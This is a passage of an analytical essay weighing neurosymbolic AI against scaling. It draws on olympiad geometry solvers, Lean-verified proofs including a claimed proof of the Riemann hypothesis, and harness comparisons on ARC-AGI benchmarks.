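An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 problems. GPT-4, a far larger network than AlphaGeometry's, solved none when it had to write whole proofs. In early 2024, a small specialised network paired with a symbolic engine therefore beat a large general one. More data and computation helped the hybrid, though not dramatically. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems with a fifth of its training data, and also 21 when its search kept 8 candidates at each stage instead of 512.

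The table suggests that the network helped the engine solve 11 more problems. Later work that used no network makes that contribution look smaller.

### The same problems without a network

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun developed in the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into algebra. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes

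x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to c(c − 2x) = 0

The base angles are equal if the two sides are equally steep:

y / x = y / (c − x), which simplifies to y(c − 2x) = 0

B and C are different points, so c is not zero. The first equation then forces c − 2x to be zero, and the second follows. Wu's method carries out eliminations of this kind mechanically, and here it needs no midpoint. However, the polynomials can become enormous, and the resulting proof is hard for a person to follow.

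Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solves ten of the 30 problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) found that it solves 15. Combined with the kind of deduction AlphaGeometry's engine performs, it solves 21, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry had failed on two of these 21, so adding Wu's method brought its total to 27. It follows that Wu's method also solves five of the 11 problems that the network had seemed to add.

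HAGeo, the subject of *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), has no neural network. It uses hand-written heuristics to choose which points to add, and it solved 28 of the 30 problems. Even adding points at random matched the performance of a silver medallist.

So the network was not essential for these problems. In 2024 nobody had yet written heuristics that could replace it, and the ones Trinh and colleagues tried solved only 18 problems. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGeometry, because HAGeo's designers worked with a problem set that had been public for almost two years. Even so, AlphaGeometry seems to be better evidence for the power of deduction engines than for the power of neural networks. For a while, hand-built knowledge overtook a learned component here, the reverse of Sutton's pattern. But olympiad geometry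 is a narrow subject with fixed rules, where programmers can hope to write down most of what matters.

### A silver medal with Lean

The successor system, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Much of the gain probably came from the symbolic side. The share of problems that the system's formal language could express rose from 66% to 88%, with additions that included problems about moving points. If the success rate on expressible problems had stayed the same, the wider language alone would have raised the total to about 72%. The rest of the gain came from improvements to the search, including a language model built on Google's Gemini.

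AlphaProof deals with algebra and number theory, and uses Lean instead of a geometry engine. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formally written proof. The network proposes a step, such as using induction to prove a statement about all whole numbers. Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved, which in this example is that the statement holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. If the step is not allowed, Lean rejects it. AlphaProof trained by attempting millions of problems, and proofs that Lean accepted made it more likely to choose similar steps in future. Lean worked out the effect of each step and checked the finished proofs, but the network now largely chose the steps.

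Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. Each problem is worth seven points, so together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

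This was a strong result for hybrids, but AlphaProof also depended on scale. Because Lean checked its proofs automatically, it could train on millions of problems without a human marking the answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) similarly describes Lean-based provers in general as relying on symbolic verification to generate training data and to search.

### Gold medals in plain language

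A year later, language models without a proof assistant overtook the hybrids. At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded the proofs. One of the five was a geometry problem, which both models solved without a deduction engine.

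This is the clearest olympiad evidence in favour of scaling. No symbolic program found steps or checked the proofs, and nobody had to translate the problems first. However, both companies published little about how they trained these models, so a proof checker may have scored some of their practice attempts. If so, a symbolic program would have helped the models learn to solve the problems, even though they solved them alone.

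In *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 in 2026, the first perfect score by an AI model. It is the lightest of the three models in its family, so size was evidently not the most important factor. Huawei also announced full marks for one of its models, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026). The scores alone are not enough to determine what part, if any, symbolic programs played in training these models.

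Hybrids were still competitive. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists as a milestone that AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition, while the competition was under way. But hybrids no longer had a clear lead on problems of this length.

### From competitions to research

An olympiad proof runs to a page or two, and experienced markers can check it in an afternoon. Research proofs are often much longer, and Lean became important again in 2026 as AI systems began to produce them in large numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that an OpenAI language model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

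OpenAI formulated its entire Navier–Stokes result in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes. Anthropic used Lean in a similar way for a smaller result. In August, an unreleased version of its model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts. Claude found the argument before it was translated into Lean as a check.

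Trinh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effort of translating human proofs into machine-readable form kept machine learning out of most of mathematics. Scaling has since supplied the translation that symbolic systems lacked. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The theorem was not new, but the translation made it realistic to demand formal proofs of long new results.

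### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

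*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system. It constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions.

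Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested using a long chain of theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros there. Theta lifts are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain has length √X. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

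The central ideas therefore came from a person and a language model. Lean checked the proof and probably also provided feedback, since writing Lean code usually involves running it, reading the error messages and fixing the errors. It is unclear how much this feedback shaped the argument.

The check was unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Human experts still had to confirm that Mathlib's definition means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

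A rough calculation shows why a proof of this size needs a symbolic checker. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code. If a model got one in 100,000 wrong, with independent errors, the chance that all of them were right would be e^(−8.19), or about 0.03%. Even at one error in a million, it would be only 44%. With Lean, code that contains an error fails to compile, and the model can try again.

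Marcus's claim that reliable reasoning needs exact operations on variables fits this well, since a proof checker performs such operations. But the result counts heavily against the idea that networks only recombine familiar patterns, because the chain of theta lifts did not come from Lean. A supporter of pure scaling could add that human mathematicians also use proof assistants, which nobody takes as evidence that they cannot reason.

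The proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do on its own than OpenAI's October results, though none of those results is as famous. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all six checkers run on it. Explaining the proof is taking longer. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end in the first days, and a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working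 draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians therefore accepted the proof in late November based on the checkers' results, before any of them understood all of it.

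## Whether language models that write and run code count as neurosymbolic

In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude wrote the argument and a separate program, Lean, checked it, so the neural and symbolic parts are easy to tell apart. Coding agents are harder to classify. A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them, reads the results and revises its work. The interpreter that runs the programs is a symbolic system, but the model decides what the programs do. Marcus has a good case for his view that coding agents are neurosymbolic, but a weaker one for his claim that their success vindicates him.

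### Strict and broad definitions

The most precise definition is also the narrowest. Belle and Marcus mention a view of the field as the neural extension of weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the ways a logical formula could be true. DeepProbLog's digit sums fit this definition exactly, because the network supplies the weights and the program adds 0.42 and 0.06. The definition excludes coding agents, but it also excludes AlphaGeometry, one of the field's best-known systems.

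*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, sets two conditions for counting a system as neurosymbolic. The system must contain an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as logical rules, executable programs or proofs. Those operations must also constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or in reaching an answer. The survey excludes tool calls, document retrieval and reasoning in ordinary language, unless the model produces something that an explicit program then executes or checks.

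Belle and Marcus include any framework that combines or supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. They count code interpreters inside language-model systems, and they describe a ChatGPT extension that sent questions to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha as an early example. The two definitions can be applied to four cases:

| System | Mättas and colleagues | Belle and Marcus |
|---|---|---|
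| A model sends 37 × 48 to a calculator and repeats the answer | Borderline | Yes |
| A model writes a program that nobody runs | No | Probably not |
| A model writes a program, runs it and uses the result | Yes | Yes |
| A coding agent tests its program and revises it | Yes | Yes |

The calculator is a borderline case because it is a tool, but "37 × 48" is also a tiny program with an exact meaning, which the calculator executes. The exception for executable output therefore covers most of what coding agents do, which makes the strict definition broader than it first appears.

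Belle and Marcus leave open, in a footnote, whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, which finds values that make a logical formula true. Suppose three people, A, B and C, must sit in a row with A and B apart. With a SAT solver, the model only has to state these constraints, and the solver applies its own reasoning method to find that C sits in the middle. With Python, the model also has to write the procedure for finding the answer, because the interpreter only executes code exactly as written.

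In the argument about scaling, Marcus says reliable reasoning needs exact operations on variables, and a code interpreter performs them. But the interpreter contains no knowledge of the problems a model might use it to solve, such as seating plans, so Sutton, who objects to building human knowledge into AI systems, could accept it as a general tool.

### Claude Code and its 486 branches

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. After its source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that it works so well because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His main evidence is a file called print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line pattern-matching kernel. Much of it is an IF–THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which Marcus compares to the classical AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

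A count of branches is weak evidence that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, because any large program, such as a web browser or a payroll system, has hundreds of them. The branches would support Marcus's argument if they did some of the reasoning, such as choosing how to fix a bug, but not if they mostly displayed text and read settings. Marcus doesn't establish which they do or compare Claude Code with a version that lacks them. If branches alone were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every chatbot would qualify.

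Marcus argues more convincingly, in passing, that when a model calls code, a symbolic system does an important part of the work. For example, several models that could not write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution move by move could write a short program that produces it. Marcus had complained in 2025 that companies do not always acknowledge their use of interpreters, so people credit the language model with all of the reasoning. That complaint is reasonable when a company reports a score without saying which tools the model had.

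To test the claim that scaling is not the reason for Claude Code's success, researchers would have to change the model and its harness one at a time. The harness is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and runs its tools. Few people have published such comparisons for Claude Code, but there are many for ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games.

### Games without instructions

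ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, but not the rules or the goal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, does not consider public game scores a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games.

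The score depends on how many actions a player takes on each level, compared with a baseline from people who were new to the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains this by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A player scores 100% by completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is demanding enough that, by OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%.

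Early scores were very low. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

### Turning a game into a program

Later that month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model first decides which objects and properties to track, then writes code that predicts how each action changes them.

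Suppose the grid contains a blue square that moves one cell when the player presses "right". The model might begin with this rule:

if the action is "right" and the next cell is not grey, add 1 to x

Schema tests the program against the recorded moves. If the square once passed through a grey cell after touching a yellow one, the program's prediction is wrong, and the model has to revise the rule, perhaps by letting yellow cells open grey ones. Once the program reproduces the recorded moves, the model can use it to plan without using up actions in the real game. The program is a world model, a representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions.

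With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, against 13.3% for the same model in ARC Prize's own harness. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 98.98%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, these reruns could hardly account for a gain of 82 points.

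Schema meets even the strict definition, since an interpreter executes the rules the model writes, and those rules are tested against recorded observations. Some commenters on Hacker News considered this cheating, like using a calculator in an algebra exam. Others replied that a player has to understand a game before writing a simulator of it. They seem right, because every action used to discover the rules counts against the score.

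### Programs, memory or better models?

Part of Schema's advantage comes from memory. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe two problems with ARC Prize's harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. These changes added no rules, solver or interpreter, but they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

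Experiments with a similar agent, baseline1, make it unclear how much of the remaining gap between 38% and 95% comes from executable programs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists baseline1 at 99.0% on the public games for $400. Like Schema, it writes a program of each game and checks it against past observations. One comparison covered four versions, all running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With GPT-5.5, a version that only had to describe the game in words beat one that had to write a program but did not have to check it exactly against past observations. The version with exact checks always came first, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources.

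With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the version that used words completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This suggests that developers no longer need to require an executable world model if the language model is strong enough. It does not test a network working alone, because Codex can still run code.

The choice of model also matters a great deal, because an interpreter is of little use to a model that cannot work out what code to write. The original baseline1 scored 41% with GPT-5.4 and 58% with GPT-5.5. An adaptation of the agent OpenClaw scored only 5.2% in May, even though it had both memory and code execution.

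Simple harnesses have done well too. Tufa Labs built a light agent called The Duck around a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and made writing code optional. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and that hand-crafted tools hurt performance. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, describes a harness that keeps the game's history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind it, this approach used between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than specialised harnesses such as Schema, with similar scores.

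NVIDIA (2026) emphasizes the harness more. Its agent system, AVO, reached 100% with Claude Opus 5, which the company compares with 30% for the model alone. AVO probably helped a lot, but the comparison does not measure how much, because the 100% is for the public games and the 30% matches ARC Prize's result on the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

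### GPT-6 Astra's own symbols

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as Bigio and Sanders had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at several levels of reasoning effort. At the four levels below, each run with the Provider Adapter cost less than $20,000, while those with the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and just over $48,000. The scores were:

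| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score by 24 points, presumably because it helped the model recover information it had lost. Reasoning effort hardly mattered when Astra's memory was intact. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

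Constantin also points out that the widely reported jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% compares different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose 55 points in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing Astra's harness at maximum effort added another 36 points. The better model therefore made a larger difference than the harness change, but this is not a pure test of scaling, because OpenAI may have improved its training methods as well as using more computation.

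Scores still differ between harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard result, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 97.72% but doesn't name the harness.

The Provider Adapter adds memory but no rules, so its effect is poor evidence for neurosymbolic AI. Astra's use of that memory is more interesting. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, expressing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

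Marcus has claimed that Astra vindicates him, and its use of rules fits his view that good reasoning involves symbols. But supporters of scaling can reply that a trained network produced the rules and the shorthand itself, for games it had not seen. That counts against Marcus's claim that developers must build in symbolic machinery. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness executes the shorthand, so Astra would not meet the strict definition, whereas Schema does.

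Astra's notes alone do not show how it chose its actions, because a model can write down a rule without using it to choose its next move. Its training may also have included programs that an interpreter ran and scored, in which case a symbolic system would have helped teach it to write rules. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that networks cannot form and use such rules in unfamiliar situations.

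### What symbols save

ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, allows a cleaner comparison of cost. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule is different in every task.

Case and Danger present AlexNot, a solver with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses an evolutionary method to search for short programs that reproduce the examples, varying promising candidates and keeping the better ones. If every "after" grid is a mirror image of its "before" grid, a program that lists all the output cells would reproduce the examples, but "flip left to right" is much shorter and also works on a new grid. Hand-written pattern matchers, based on ideas such as counting and movement, guide the search.

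AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks at $0.000035 each, which Case and Danger say is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025. That year's winner, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination is better than either system alone. This is plausible, but the three scores come from different sets of tasks.

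Having a language model write programs can also save money. On the semi-private tasks, Eric Pang's system, which evolves a library of Python programs, scored 26.0% for $476. Jeremy Berman's, which evolves instructions in ordinary language, scored 29.4% for $3,648. The Python system scored 3.4 percentage points lower at about an eighth of the cost, though the designs also differ in other ways.

Neural systems have since moved far ahead on accuracy. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest, which required entries to run offline, with 91.25%. In the same contest, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. AlexNot is still very cheap to run on tasks whose rules its search can find, but it fails on about 87% of the public tasks.
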